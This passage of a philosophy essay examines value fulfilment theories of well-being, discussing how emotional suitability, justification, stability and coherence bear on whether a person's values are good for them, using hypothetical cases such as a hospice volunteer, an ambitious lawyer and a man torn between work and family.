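Raibley and Tiberius take a more definite position in a 2026 handbook chapter. According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, they now say that it is "directly good for you" to prize things without inner conflict, so that motives, judgements and feelings align. This alignment need not be a separate good. On the pattern analysis of valuing, someone whose feelings conflict with their motives and judgements only partly values the thing in question. The monk succeeds at something he only partly values, and so benefits less from his success than a monk who loved the silence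 would.

This seems the best of the available replies, and it allows for different kinds of ascetic. Some may value the struggle itself and find it exhilarating to master a craving, which they couldn't do without contrary feelings. The reply explains Claudia's anxiety less well, since the anxiety seems bad for her in itself and more than a missing benefit.

Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, answer that people have aversions as well as goals, and that pain and nausea are bad for people who are averse to them. Claudia is presumably averse to feeling anxious, even if she thinks the anxiety is worth enduring. *Less than Zero?* (2022) agrees that a theory has to recognise some experiences as bad for people, and not merely as lacking something good. But an account based on aversions still applies only if the person minds the experience.

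### Someone who values nothing

Suppose a man is so depressed that he finds no value in anything. *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) argues that such people are a problem for the desire theory. They want almost nothing and get nearly all of it, so the theory seems to imply that they are relatively well off. Value fulfilment theory avoids that result, because a man with no values has none fulfilled, but he has none frustrated either. Tiberius insists that his life is going badly, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how she can say so if what is good or bad for him depends on what he cares about.

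A depressed person's feelings may be evidence that he cares about more than he thinks. If he is tormented by guilt because he feels nothing for his children, they still matter to him. Many depressed people are probably in this position. For others, the theory can appeal to feelings as a means of fulfilling values. A year of depression leaves a person unable to pursue what he valued before and would value again, and the theory assesses fulfilment over the long term.

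Neither answer covers a man who has been numb for as long as he can remember, will never recover and minds nothing. Tiberius and DeYoung recognise that he poses a different problem from pain, because he has no aversions to appeal to. They think a theory informed by psychology can still explain what is bad about his condition. The reviewer suggests that his emotional nature includes an unmet basic need to care about something. That is plausible, but it means his life goes badly because of a fact about human beings that he doesn't care about. A theorist who accepts it has given up the claim that a person's own values alone determine how well his life goes. The case of a baby with an earache already gave some reason to give up that claim, and it would be better to do so in both cases than to search for values that neither the man nor the baby has.

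### Feelings that someone else taught

Lynn's shame is a lasting emotional disposition too. She may have learned it before she was ten, and her marriage suits it very well. Why should her values fit her attraction to women and not her shame?

Feelings a person was taught can count too. A woman who sings in a choir may love hymns only because her grandmother sang them to her, but that doesn't show that singing doesn't suit her. A better question than whether a feeling was taught is how it responds to experience. If Lynn made friends who accepted her and saw other women living happily together, her shame might well fade, but her attraction wouldn't. Exposing her feelings to experience in this way is close to Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, and her shame might survive it.

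The kind of feeling a person has may also be a clue to whether a value was imposed. Raibley considers whether Claudia's parents implanted her love of status by criticising her and withholding affection when she pursued anything else. He thinks not, because on Higgins's model people who live up to imposed ideals usually feel calm but empty, whereas Claudia is anxious. This is rather weak evidence, since a daughter who learned that affection depended on winning might feel calm after each success but soon become anxious about the next. She may not know herself whether the value is her own, as *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors* notes that people can find it hard to distinguish their own values from social expectations.

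The hardest case is an upbringing that fully shapes a person's feelings as well as her values. A woman's parents might teach her that a wife should devote herself to her husband's career, and also teach her to enjoy doing so. She feels joy as well as relief when he succeeds, and has no hidden longing for another life. Her value is emotionally suitable, and the same may be true of the values of some people who have become content under oppression. But the same lessons produced both her value and her joy, so her joy is poor evidence that the lessons were sound. If she begins to wonder whether they were, she will have to ask what reasons she has for living as she does.

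## Justification and stability: whether a value has reasons behind it and lasts

A wife who doubts what her parents taught her about serving her husband's career needs reasons as well as feelings, and needs to know whether those reasons would still convince her in ten years. A value's justification is the set of reasons that, in her own judgment, she has for holding it. Its stability is its tendency to persist through time, experience and reflection.

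Tiberius discusses both justification and stability in *The Reflective Life* (2008). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book is about how people should choose what to pursue, and leaves open what they should choose. Its basic requirement, that a person's life should be able to bear her own survey, comes from the end of David Hume's *Treatise*. Tiberius calls this the "pat on the back" standard in *mostly elephant ergo*, an interview with Richard Marshall.

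### Commitments that hold up

Tiberius calls the values that guide such a survey "value commitments". They are stable, they move the person to act, and they are open to justification. Someone who takes up the cello in January and has forgotten it by March was never committed to it, and someone who admires opera but never feels like listening to any isn't committed to opera.

In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) illustrates the need for stability with G. K. Chesterton's example of a man who wants a blue world and starts painting it. If the man changes his favourite colour every day, he will make no progress. Lenman remarks that such a man may be good at logic but is bad at living. He adds that a lasting taste lets people give reasons for their choices. A woman who has always loved blue can explain that she bought a vase because it is blue, but if her tastes changed every hour, she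 could say only that she wanted it.

A value can be stable even if a person's enthusiasm for it varies from day to day. Lenman credits Tiberius with the observation that people can endorse something more steadily than they want it, as the depressed gardener did with her garden.

Tiberius calls the relation between stability and justification "reciprocal". Suppose Maria has volunteered at a hospice for six years, and her brother tells her she is wasting her evenings. She knows she is good at calming frightened people, and she remembers the stranger who sat with her own mother. She can answer him with these reasons, and she will probably carry on. If she could say only that she had signed up once and never stopped, his remark might make her leave.

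Those six years also give Maria a reason to continue that she didn't have in her first month. She has had dull shifts, distressing ones, and a winter when she nearly gave up, and she still finds the work worthwhile. This is evidence that hospice work suits her and isn't a passing enthusiasm, and she can cite it the next time someone challenges her.

Tiberius does not infer from this that every stable value is justified, or that every justified value lasts. Maria's commitment gains support from having survived occasions when she might have given it up. Duration alone is not a reason to hold a value, because if it were, people could make their values better justified by not thinking about them.

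### Where the reasons come from

Tiberius recognises no standard for what a person should value that lies outside all of her commitments. Maria's reasons therefore have to come from within her outlook, but she has more to draw on there than one might expect.

Some of Maria's reasons for volunteering at the hospice are other things she values, such as kindness and her mother's memory. On Tiberius's account, any value commitment can serve as a reason for another. Doubts about one value can therefore spread to others that depend on it. If Maria volunteered out of religious faith and then began to lose it, she would have less reason to volunteer.

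Tiberius holds that experience also has to confirm a value, in the sense that the person finds pursuing it enjoyable or rewarding. Some reasons for valuing a thing are available only to people who have tried it. In *Wisdom and Perspective*, Tiberius (2005) takes an example from Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*, in which a reserved businessman, held hostage and facing death, discovers romantic love. He could not have learned its value by thinking harder about his life, because he didn't know that anything was missing from it.

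Finally, it matters whether her beliefs about the hospice are true. According to Raibley, attachments tend to last when people understand what they are attached to, and are unlikely to survive for long when they rest on a serious misunderstanding. Raibley adds that when pursuing one value gets in the way of another, the person risks mental discomfort and failure, either of which can loosen her attachment. But pursuing a value that follows from her other values reinforces them.

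This explanation describes what usually happens, so it misses some cases. A man might give a tenth of his income to a charity because he believes it feeds children, when in fact the director keeps the money. If nobody exposes the fraud, his devotion may last until he dies. Raibley could reply that the man doesn't really value the charity, since an attitude that depends mainly on false beliefs is not genuine valuing. But the man plans his budget around his gifts and is proud of them. If he learned the truth, he would be more likely to say that he had valued a fraud than that he had never valued the charity.

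A better explanation is that he values the charity *because* it feeds children, and it doesn't. His value fails by his own standard whether or not he finds out. This explanation depends on what he would think if he knew more, so a theory based on values can't avoid idealising altogether. The idealisation is modest, like the one we use to conclude that the dehydrated Lonnie should avoid milk. But the theory has an advantage over theories of full information, because the man's own reason for valuing the charity determines which facts are relevant. That reason makes the director's bank statements relevant, but not his taste in music.

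### Why does she want prestige?

Haybron stipulated that Claudia, the ambitious attorney in his example, had made no mistakes. A second hypothetical lawyer, Ruth, values prestige but understands herself less well. In her forties she begins to learn how she came to value it. People often treat such discoveries as discrediting, and philosophers call the attempt to discredit an attitude by explaining its origin "debunking".

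Debunking works well on beliefs about independent facts. If a man learns that a hypnotist made him believe his train leaves at noon, he should check the timetable, because he would believe this whatever time the train left. But if nothing is valuable apart from what people value, Ruth has no independent facts to check her values against. All her values have causes, and none of them came from detecting an independent truth about what is worth caring about. If that were enough to discredit her love of prestige, it would also discredit her love for her children. A discovery undermines a particular value only if it affects something that supports that value.

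Ruth first recalls that her parents made a great fuss over school prizes and little else. This explains how her ambition began, but it has no bearing on the reasons she would give for it now. She would say that she gets the most difficult cases, judges listen to her, and lawyers whose work she admires respect her. In another family she might have grown up wanting other things, just as she might have grown up speaking another language.

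Then she finds old letters from her father. She had always assumed that her success made him proud, but the letters show that he never cared what she did for a living. This does undermine her value, because she has lost one of her reasons for it. The more she relied on his pride, the greater the loss. The damage comes from the belief being false, and would be the same however she had acquired it.

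She has also told herself that a big reputation would let her defend unpopular clients. Looking through her diaries, she notices that she has had the reputation for eight years and has not taken on a single one. The reason is still a good one, but it can't be what has kept her pursuing a reputation. She can either start taking such clients or stop giving them as her reason.

The diaries also show that whenever Ruth had doubts, she took on another case and was too busy to pursue them. This makes her twenty years of loyalty weaker evidence in favour of prestige than she had supposed, though it doesn't count against prestige itself. It would make sense for her to take a few months' leave, or to have lunch with a colleague who left the firm and ask her what she misses.

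Suppose, lastly, that Ruth learns that the senior partners deliberately made new recruits feel insecure so that they would compete for status. Most people would find this more troubling than the school prizes, partly because Ruth values her independence and hates being manipulated, so the origin of her ambition conflicts with something else she cares about. The insecurity may also still be affecting her, in which case some of her pleasure in success is only relief. Ruth therefore has good reason to examine the value again. But if she does so with all this in mind, and still finds her standing worth having for reasons she accepts, the partners' motives don't oblige her to give it up.

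### Lasting for the wrong reasons

Ruth's busy diary illustrates a general objection, which is that even great stability seems to do little to recommend a value. One sect member may keep his faith because he refuses to read its critics, and another because he feels terror whenever he begins to doubt. A third man has gone to the same club every Thursday for thirty years and could not say why.

Lenman answers with the case of Derek, who falls in with neo-Nazis as a teenager. Later he begins to see their ideology as hateful nonsense, but he worries that dropping it would make his outlook unstable. Lenman calls this thought stupid. Travellers who keep changing direction won't get far, but one going the wrong way should still turn round. Stability is one good thing among others, and people can have too much of it.

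A value can also fail to last for bad reasons. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who intends to give away the estate he will inherit, but expects to be a conservative by then. If he expects to lose his ideals because wealth is comfortable, and not because he will have learned anything, their loss would be no evidence against them. Whether his ideals will last therefore can't be all that matters in deciding whether to discount them now. Lenman thinks the nobleman has a grave problem, since at one age or another he will be ashamed of how he lives, but the problem may lie with the older man's values.

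How a value survives therefore matters. Tiberius (2012), in *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, draws on research into what ordinary people mean by wisdom to derive several norms of good judgement, including humility about what one knows, efforts to overcome bias, empathy, and open-mindedness towards other people and the lessons of experience. The sect member who won't read critics keeps his faith by ignoring these norms. The man who can't face his doubts may deserve more sympathy, but he hasn't tested his faith either.

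Tiberius defends open-mindedness about values, but also raises a problem for it when introducing another paper. If moral truths are not "out there", what are we being open to? Open-mindedness may even be dangerous, because people could lose important convictions without getting any closer to the truth. The earlier cases suggest one defence, that we have plenty to discover even if values depend on our minds. Ruth can find out what her father thought, what her work does to her family, and how a different life would feel.

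Alsharif (2020), in *Moral contingency and open-mindedness*, argues that Tiberius's defence fails, and that open-mindedness matters because it helps us justify our moral judgements to ourselves. This suggestion fits fairly well with Tiberius's account of stability, and it need not be limited to morality. For example, a man who has refused to hear the case against his faith can take little reassurance from still believing.

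Louis Loeb (not Don Loeb, who criticised full-information theories) interprets Hume as explaining justification itself in terms of stability. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts this reading and criticises Tiberius for neglecting the pressure that Hume thought other people put on our judgements. Hume thought we pick up one another's feelings through sympathy, so we find it hard to stay settled in our own view when people around us disagree. He also asked people to judge character from a common viewpoint, which helps to make their judgements impartial.

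But sympathy doesn't reach everyone. Louis Loeb (2018), responding to an essay by the philosopher Erin Kelly, discusses people whom others stigmatise or fail to notice. If a whole town shuns one family, the townspeople may never waver, because none of them feels the family's distress. Kelly considers such distortions of sympathy an especially urgent problem for a theory that bases morality on feelings and explains its authority by stability. Tiberius's norm of empathy would require the townspeople to find out how the family feels. But if they don't accept the norm, it is hard to criticise them without appealing to something they don't already value.

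### Reasons that lean on one another

Maria volunteers because she values kindness. If someone asked why she values it, she might say that the people she most admires are kind. If they then asked why she admires those people, she might mention things they do, such as sitting with the dying. Her reasons seem circular.

Christine Korsgaard put a related challenge to philosophers in Hume's tradition. She argued that if reasons come from what people happen to care about, their ultimate source is a bare decision to treat some end as worth pursuing. She called someone who accepts this a heroic existentialist, and doubted that a self-conscious person could live with it. Tiberius (2000), in *Humean heroism*, replies that desires and similar attitudes can justify actions if they are organised in the right way. Lenman (2018), in *The That*, explains that Tiberius requires more than a choice, because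 the person's commitments must also form a pattern in which she takes herself to have reasons for them. She can question any one of them in the light of the others, but not all of them at once. Lenman compares her to Otto Neurath's sailors, who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never bring it into dry dock.

This seems right but incomplete. Maria's values support one another, but her experience and the facts also bear on them, so the justification is less circular than it looks. If she found out that the patients dreaded her visits, her admiration for kind people would give her no reason to keep visiting.

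The reply does not count against Derek's old comrades if their hatreds support one another and they enjoy acting on them. The older Derek dismisses his youthful ideals as unreasonable by relying on his current outlook, which his younger self would have dismissed just as firmly. Lenman accepts this and calls it "really just holism", meaning that people always have to judge some of their commitments by others. When Marshall raised the case of Pol Pot, Tiberius likewise accepted that an evil person could have a life that is good for him, though she expects this to be rarer than we might fear. She also holds that moral reasons sometimes override a person's other aims.

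Korsgaard makes a stronger claim, that every agent is subject to a single law of practical reason, Kant's categorical imperative. If she were right, Derek's comrades would be making a mistake by a standard they could not disown. Lenman is unpersuaded by one of her main arguments, which is that a person's purposes can't by themselves make sense of what he does. To explain why Ernest is eating salad at a particular restaurant at noon, Lenman mentions that Ernest teaches at one o'clock, worries about his health, and wants to get to know Jane, who is a vegetarian. Once we know enough of Ernest's purposes, we can make sense of his lunch without the categorical imperative.

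### What if she doesn't care?

Tiberius's account assumes that people want to live in a way they could approve of on reflection. But this wish may be like any other value, which some people hold and others don't. If so, it seems a weak foundation for a standard.

Tiberius's answer depends on distinguishing contingent attitudes from arbitrary ones. Roughly, an attitude is contingent if the person might not have had it, and arbitrary if nothing supports her having it. A father's love for his daughter is contingent, because he might never have met her mother. But he has plenty of reasons to love her, and it would be strange for him to love her less after thinking about how he met her mother. Tiberius argues that only arbitrariness would threaten the authority of reflection. The desire to live reflectively is contingent, but she argues that it is not arbitrary, because having it is part of being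 a reflective person.

The last step resembles Korsgaard's way of arguing but achieves less. It gives reflective people a reason not to regard their wish as a mere whim, but it can't show anyone else that they ought to be reflective. Tiberius told Marshall that she has nothing to say to people who honestly place no value on such a life, but she thinks almost everyone does value it, since no one wants to regret how they have lived. Lenman agrees that someone without this concern would be very odd but not necessarily irrational. Tiberius's stronger claim, that reflective people are committed to life-satisfaction and self-direction, needs a separate defence.

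Her concession is reasonable in a theory that judges people by their own standards. It also exempts fewer people than it seems to, because people can care about the standard without reflecting much. A farmer may never have wondered whether his life is justified. But if it would crush him to learn that the neighbours he has helped for forty years always despised him, he cares how his life would look to him if he saw it clearly.

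### Knowing when to stop

Even if a good life has to survive reflection, it doesn't follow that people should reflect as much as they can. Some psychologists and philosophers, including Jonathan Haidt and John Doris, suspect that reflection does little for people's decisions or even makes them worse. Tiberius disputed this in a 2013 paper, "In Defense of Reflection", according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy Tag*. But she agrees that people can think about their values too much, and *The Reflective Life* treats knowing when to stop as a crucial part of wisdom.

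One reason is that reflecting on a value can get in the way of living by it. Tiberius distinguishes a reflective perspective, in which a person asks whether her values are justified, from practical perspectives, in which she is absorbed in one set of values and sets that question aside. A father has to respond lovingly to his children without stopping to ask why fatherhood is worthwhile. If Maria asked herself at a patient's bedside whether hospice work was still justified, she would be attending to the wrong thing. She would also learn less, because being absorbed in the work is how she finds out what is good about it.

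Tiberius cites research suggesting that people who analyse their reasons just before making a choice are less satisfied with it later. She concludes that it can be better to think about one's values when no decision is pending, and to trust one's feelings when choosing. She still wants people to have a justification available, because they need one when their feelings conflict or when someone asks for their advice.

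A dogmatist could use this advice as an excuse, saying that it is never the right moment to think about his faith, just as Ruth was always too busy for her doubts. Maria also puts the question off, but she is willing to come back to it. Tiberius told Marshall that people can manage well enough without this kind of thinking "until there's a conflict, until we don't know what to do". Maria can go months without thinking about her reasons, but she will need them if the hospice asks for a third evening a week and her son complains that she is never at home.

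## Coherence: whether a person's values can be fulfilled together

Maria has good reasons to volunteer at the hospice and good reasons to be at home with her son, but she can't do both on the same evening. There may be nothing wrong with either value. Even if she loved the hospice work, had excellent reasons for it and would still love it in ten years, she would still have to choose between the two. This is a problem of coherence, which depends on how her values relate to one another.

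### What coherence means

Philosophers use "coherence" to mean several things. Economists usually mean consistent preferences, which the woman with circular preferences among three flats lacks. Maria's preferences may be consistent. If she ranks an evening with her son above a third evening at the hospice, and never ranks them the other way round, her preferences contain no circle, but she still has to give up something she values.

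Maria's values are not compatible in practice, which would require enough time, money, ability and opportunity to fulfil them all. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, describes coherence requirements as being about which combinations of attitudes it is rational to have. Compatibility also depends on the world. If the hospice moved its shifts to school hours, Maria's values would become compatible without her changing.

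Coherence can also mean mutual support, where one value gives a reason for another. The dissertation *Value Coherence* argues that values are justified by this kind of support, and that our reasons for valuing things like beauty, happiness and autonomy depend on one another. But values can support each other and still be incompatible. Maria's love for her late mother gives her a reason to sit with the dying and a reason to be a good mother, and these compete for her evenings. Conversely, a man can play chess on Tuesdays and swim on Fridays, though neither gives him a reason to do the other.

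Value fulfilment theory requires a person's values to be compatible, or "mutually realizable", according to *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*. Raibley similarly defines coherent values as ones that a person can realise together over time. Neither account requires each value to support the others.

Some philosophers think coherence requires more than compatibility. In *Moral Reason*, Julia Markovits argues that there is something "arbitrary and dogmatic" about having many unrelated ends and no deeper explanation of why they matter. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, replies that "incoherent" can mean either inconsistent or merely unsystematic, and that being unsystematic isn't contradicting oneself. He thinks any further requirement must be justified by showing that people who violate it fail to take the means to what they really value. Compatibility passes this test,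 because someone whose values defeat one another is failing at something she cares about. Merely having unrelated ends, like the man who swims and plays chess, involves no such failure.

Mutual support is still useful because it lets people do more with the same time. Tiberius mentions valuing marathons as a means to health and the piano as a way of valuing music. If Maria's son came to help in the hospice garden, one afternoon could serve both her values.

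### A life rich in fulfilled values

Compatibility can't be the whole aim, because people could achieve it by valuing almost nothing. Tiberius's ideal is a "value full" life, in which a person gets the most value fulfilment she can over time, given her personality and environment. To fulfil a value, she must succeed by its standards while still thinking those standards matter to how well her life goes. A man promoted after he has stopped caring about his career doesn't fulfil a value.

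Tiberius doesn't think each person has a single best life. A young woman might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, and values are too complex and too open to interpretation for anyone to rank every possible life. The ideal is therefore a set of lives that are roughly equally rich in fulfilment. This set changes as people make choices. Someone who has practised law for twenty years has less to gain from medical school than she did at the start of her career. Before people have children, some of their best possible lives may be childless, but afterwards almost all of them include their children being healthy and happy.

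Tiberius criticises a person's current values by comparing them with the lives in this set. She asks whether changing those values would bring the person closer to a life in which they succeed at what they care about, rather than asking what they would value if they were fully informed or perfectly rational.

The theory assesses fulfilment over a person's whole life, so what matters most to her now doesn't settle this question. Raibley imagines a 29-year-old dissident who values democratic reform above all else. She joins a protest that will advance it, knowing that the state will execute her. She fulfils her greatest value, but she would probably have had more total fulfilment over a normal lifespan. Raibley concludes that the theory allows for self-sacrifice. The dissident may still be right to protest, since her own well-being isn't the only thing that matters to her.

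It is unclear how to measure fulfilment over a life. Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life need not be the sum of the well-being at each of its moments. Suppose two violinists each have ten bad years and ten good ones, but one struggles and then succeeds, while the other succeeds and then declines. Many people would prefer the first life. If they are right, we can't measure fulfilment over a life just by adding it up year by year.

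### Thinness, novels and a church

Tiberius's clearest example of a value that fails this comparison is the thinness that a woman with anorexia pursues. It conflicts with her health and even her life, without which she can't fulfil any value. Raibley adds that any success she still has at work or with her friends is partly luck. Her friends can point all this out just by knowing what else she cares about, without having any view about how much thinness is worth.

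Her best course is usually to stop valuing thinness altogether, because caring about it somewhat less might not be enough to save her health. If part of what she values is self-discipline, she may find it in learning an instrument, but she would be keeping a different value, not a milder version of valuing thinness.

Jane, another of Tiberius's examples, values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it and can expect only frustration. Here the conflict is between her abilities and the particular form her values have taken. She could take up an art she is better at, or come to see what is creative in other work she does well. Either would be a reinterpretation, which keeps the value and changes what counts as fulfilling it. Tiberius adds that if Jane is never going to give up her dream of being a writer, trying to talk her out of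 it may do no good.

A third repair is to change how much weight a value has. Maria might decide that two evenings a week are enough, and stop thinking of a good volunteer as someone who never says no. She would still value the hospice, but her son would come first when he needed her.

All three repairs are possible for Joe, the gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. He could reinterpret his faith and join a church that accepts him, give romantic relationships less weight, or give up either romance or his religion. Tiberius says that if she were his friend she would probably suggest another church, but she isn't sure this would help. Joe may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would damn him, or he may not care very much about romance. He might also conclude from the suggestion that his friend has never understood his faith, and lose one of the few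 people he can talk to.

Tiberius takes her theory's explanation of why such cases are hard as a point in its favour. That is reasonable, but the theory leaves a lot undecided. Joe's conflict exists only because of what his church teaches. If its members changed their minds, he wouldn't have to change his values. When a person's values are incompatible because other people treat him badly, changing his values may be the most practical remedy without being the fairest.

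### Bob's arithmetic

Tiberius's last case seems easier. Bob values meaningful work and family life, but he doesn't have enough time for both. Tiberius argues that a theory favouring fulfilment need not tell him to drop one, because he may well get more fulfilment in total by achieving each to a lesser degree.

She gives no numbers, but an invented example can illustrate her point. Suppose Bob values work and family equally, and that his fulfilment in each is the square root of the share of his time it gets. The square root represents diminishing returns, since the first hours do more good than the last. If *t* is the share he gives to work, his score is

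½√*t* + ½√(1 − *t*)

If he gives all his time to work, he scores 0.5. If he divides it equally, he scores about 0.71, which is the highest score he can get while he values both equally. So far this supports Tiberius's view.

But suppose Bob stops valuing his family. Work now has full weight and gets all his time, so his score rises to 1 because he cares about less. Caring about more would lower his score, to only 0.5 if he had four equally important values and gave each a quarter of his time.

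The central objection to using fulfilment as the standard for values is that, if the only aim is as much fulfilment as possible, people can achieve it by dropping values that are hard to fulfil or adopting easy ones.

The score above is an average, but Tiberius speaks of total fulfilment, so the theorist could instead add up Bob's fulfilment in each value without dividing by the number of values. The table compares the two methods. In the last row, Bob takes up a third value, as important to him as the others, that he can fulfil completely without spending any time on it.

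| Bob's situation | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Values both, gives all his time to work | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Values both, divides his time equally | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Stops valuing family, gives all his time to work | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Values both, and adds an effortless value | 0.80 | 2.41 |

If we count the total, Bob no longer gains just by ceasing to care about his family. However, if he comes to care twice as much about work as a result, his work counts double and his total rises to 2. He also gains even more from the effortless value under the total than under the average. As in Parfit's drug example, he benefits by acquiring an attitude that he can easily satisfy.

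Tiberius doubts that anyone can measure small gains and losses in a real person's fulfilment, but the objection concerns large gains. It depends on whether such a gain is an improvement when a person achieves it by ceasing to care about something.

### Would it be a mistake to care less?

Tiberius points out that an ordinary man who abandoned his family probably wouldn't do much better at work, because working very long hours brings little progress and his health and enjoyment would suffer. Raibley adds that people find it harder to change what they really care about than to cultivate new desires or lower their standards, so there is no shortcut to well-being. Both are right about most people, but their replies show only that shedding a value usually fails. They leave open whether anything is wrong with shedding a value when it succeeds.

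Dorsey imagines a case in which it would succeed. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and has a good chance of becoming one. She could take the final tests, or take a pill that would make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, even though she would be equally well off either way.

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, argues that both choices are equally prudent. If thinking for longer, rather than a pill, would change Faith's preference, it would be odd to call that a mistake. In another of Heathwood's cases, Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white but would prefer grey if he kept thinking, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. It doesn't seem to matter whether he stops thinking or continues.

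Heathwood chose Riesen partly because Riesen has no long-held wish about the colour that might distort our judgement. But on a theory based on values, the difference between a long attachment and a passing preference matters. Riesen can switch to grey without betraying anything, but it doesn't follow that Bob can do the same with his children.

Another of Heathwood's examples shows why we shouldn't rule out adapting preferences to circumstances altogether. Steven is depressed and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. He currently doesn't care about the weather. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He should obviously take the one that would make him prefer the cold. Bob's case seems objectionable because he would lose something that already matters to him.

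The other standards for values may explain this. Emotional suitability gives Bob a reason to keep valuing his family as long as he still loves them, because otherwise his feelings would have no place in his life. But if he took a pill that removed the love too, a life devoted to work would suit him perfectly. The theorist could say that the pill damages an emotional nature that ought to be fulfilled. That would make emotional fulfilment good for Bob in itself, which is a move towards an objective theory that the theorist might also make in response to the case of the ascetic monk.

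Stability doesn't settle the matter either. A man who cares only about work will have nothing left if his firm closes. But modest values may last longer than ambitious ones simply because they are easier to fulfil. A person who values only a daily walk and a quiet house might keep those values all her life.

Justification is a better test than joint fulfilment. Before he changes, Bob values his family for reasons such as his children's need for him and the years he has spent with his wife. He would score higher if he didn't value them, but that is no reason to think they don't deserve his care. His work gives him a reason to spend fewer hours at home, but not to stop caring about his family. For the woman with anorexia, however, her health, her friendships and her work all give her reasons to stop valuing thinness.

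This suggests restricting the theory so that giving up a value counts as an improvement only if other things the person values give her a reason to do so, beyond having less to fulfil. The restriction explains why it is better for Jane to find another art than to stop valuing creativity.

It has a drawback, however, because it gives authority to the values a person starts with. Once Bob has lost his love for his family, he no longer has the reasons that counted against losing it, and his new outlook may be fully justified by its own standards. The theorist can say that he is worse off only by judging him by an outlook he no longer has. But people also outgrow values for good reasons, and Derek, the former neo-Nazi, shouldn't be judged by the values he held as a teenager. The theorist can reply that Derek learned something that undermined his old ideals, whereas Bob only took a pill. That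 distinction is right, but it means that how good a life is depends on how the person came by her values as well as on how far they are fulfilled.

Raibley instead treats well-being as resemblance to a model of someone who functions well as an agent. Such a person "has and realizes a robust array of values", revises them in the light of evidence, and has little conflict between her values and her emotions. A man with only one value falls short of this model however well he fulfils that value, which directly answers the objection. But if Bob now cares only about work, it is hard to see why he should care about having a wide range of values. He could object that the model describes a good life for most people but not for him.

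### Making beliefs coherent

Coherence has a different role in Dorsey's own theory of well-being. Dorsey holds that subjectivists should idealise a person's attitudes, but not in the way most of them do. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, explains that Dorsey idealises in order to find out what a person values, and then counts those values as they are. The theory can be put as follows:

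*X* is good for *S* if and only if *S* would believe this if her beliefs about what is good for her were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways *X* might be.

Suppose a student believes that being a philosopher is good for her but doesn't believe this of reading, writing, arguing or anything else that philosophers do. Dorsey would say that we can't tell what she values until her beliefs fit together. She would have to either come to believe that these activities are good for her or stop believing that being a philosopher is. The second condition deals with a student who wants to be a philosopher because she expects it to make her rich and famous.

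This kind of coherence concerns a person's beliefs and doesn't require that she can fulfil everything she values. Joe can consistently believe that his church and a loving relationship are both good for him, even though he can't have both, so coherence on Dorsey's account gives him no reason to give up either. The account doesn't reward people for shedding values, because it uses coherence to identify their values, not to make them easier to fulfil, but it also gives people like Joe and Maria less help.

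Kelley shows that a person can have coherent beliefs too easily. In Kelley's example, Felicity becomes convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone, then has a happy marriage, loving children, a successful career and great skill as a pianist. Mallory comes to accept the same theory, and is then imprisoned and tortured every day. Neither has any incoherent beliefs about what is good for her, because neither believes that anything is. On Dorsey's account, then, nothing benefits Felicity, and if the account treats harms in the same way, nothing harms Mallory. The two women would be equally well off, which is very hard to believe.

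Tiberius can say more about Felicity, who shows most of the pattern of valuing: she loves her children, makes plans around them and would be devastated to lose them. But Tiberius also requires that a person see her values as making her life go well, and Felicity denies that anything does. The best reply is that her denial is a theory about well-being, and that she still treats her children as mattering when she decides how to spend a Saturday. If so, Kelley's case favours accounts that include emotion and motivation over those that rely on belief alone.

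### Should people make up their minds?

Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that inner conflict is sometimes the right response to a hard situation, rather than something to repair. They call a person ambivalent if she wants something, also wants it not to happen, and doesn't judge that either would be better. A recovering addict who craves a drug but is sure he shouldn't take it is conflicted but not ambivalent.

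Their main example is someone deciding whether to have a child. She would love to raise one, but she would also love to keep her freedom, and she worries about what sort of life the child would have. Having a child would be good in some ways and bad in others, so it makes sense for her both to want it and not to want it. If she had only one of these desires, she would be overlooking either the good or the bad.

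It can also be reasonable for her not to settle which option is better. The options may be equally good, or too different to compare. The question may be too complicated for anyone to answer, or having a child may change her values so much that she has no stable standard to judge by. She still has to decide what to do, but Feldman and Hazlett point out that people can act without concluding that they chose the better option.

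Frank Jackson suggested that some conflicts of this kind are only apparent. Someone who would enjoy wine with dinner but has work to mark afterwards may prefer marking to drinking. His preferences are consistent and settled, as they are in many everyday dilemmas. But the woman deciding about a child has no such ranking. Her preferences are incomplete rather than circular, and completing them might require her to pretend to be more confident than she is.

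Frankfurt thought that people should aim to be wholehearted, and that ambivalence is sometimes wise to accept but never desirable for its own sake. Feldman and Hazlett reply that taking sides may not end the conflict. If the woman dismisses her wish for freedom as mere fear, she may still feel it as something foreign to her. If she is ambivalent because she values both her independence and the continuation of her family line, siding completely with one would betray the other. Bob would likewise betray something he values if he ended his conflict by ceasing to love his children.

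Part of this argument relies on claims about what is really good, which a subjectivist may not accept. But Feldman and Hazlett also offer a version that requires only that both options *seem* good to the person, and that version is enough here.

Their argument can be reconciled with Raibley and Tiberius's view, as reported by the University of Kansas, that valuing things without inner conflict is good for people. The surgeon's motives, judgements and feelings can align about her father and also about her work. She loves both without reservation, but they are in different countries. Someone who half wants a child is harder to fit into Raibley and Tiberius's theory, because her feelings about the same thing conflict.

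People may therefore need more coherence in their plans than in their feelings. If Maria promises the hospice a third evening and then cancels every other week, she lets down both the patients and her son. She would do better to settle on two evenings and keep to them, even if she still wishes on some Thursdays that she were at the hospice.

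## What studies show about people who reflect on their values

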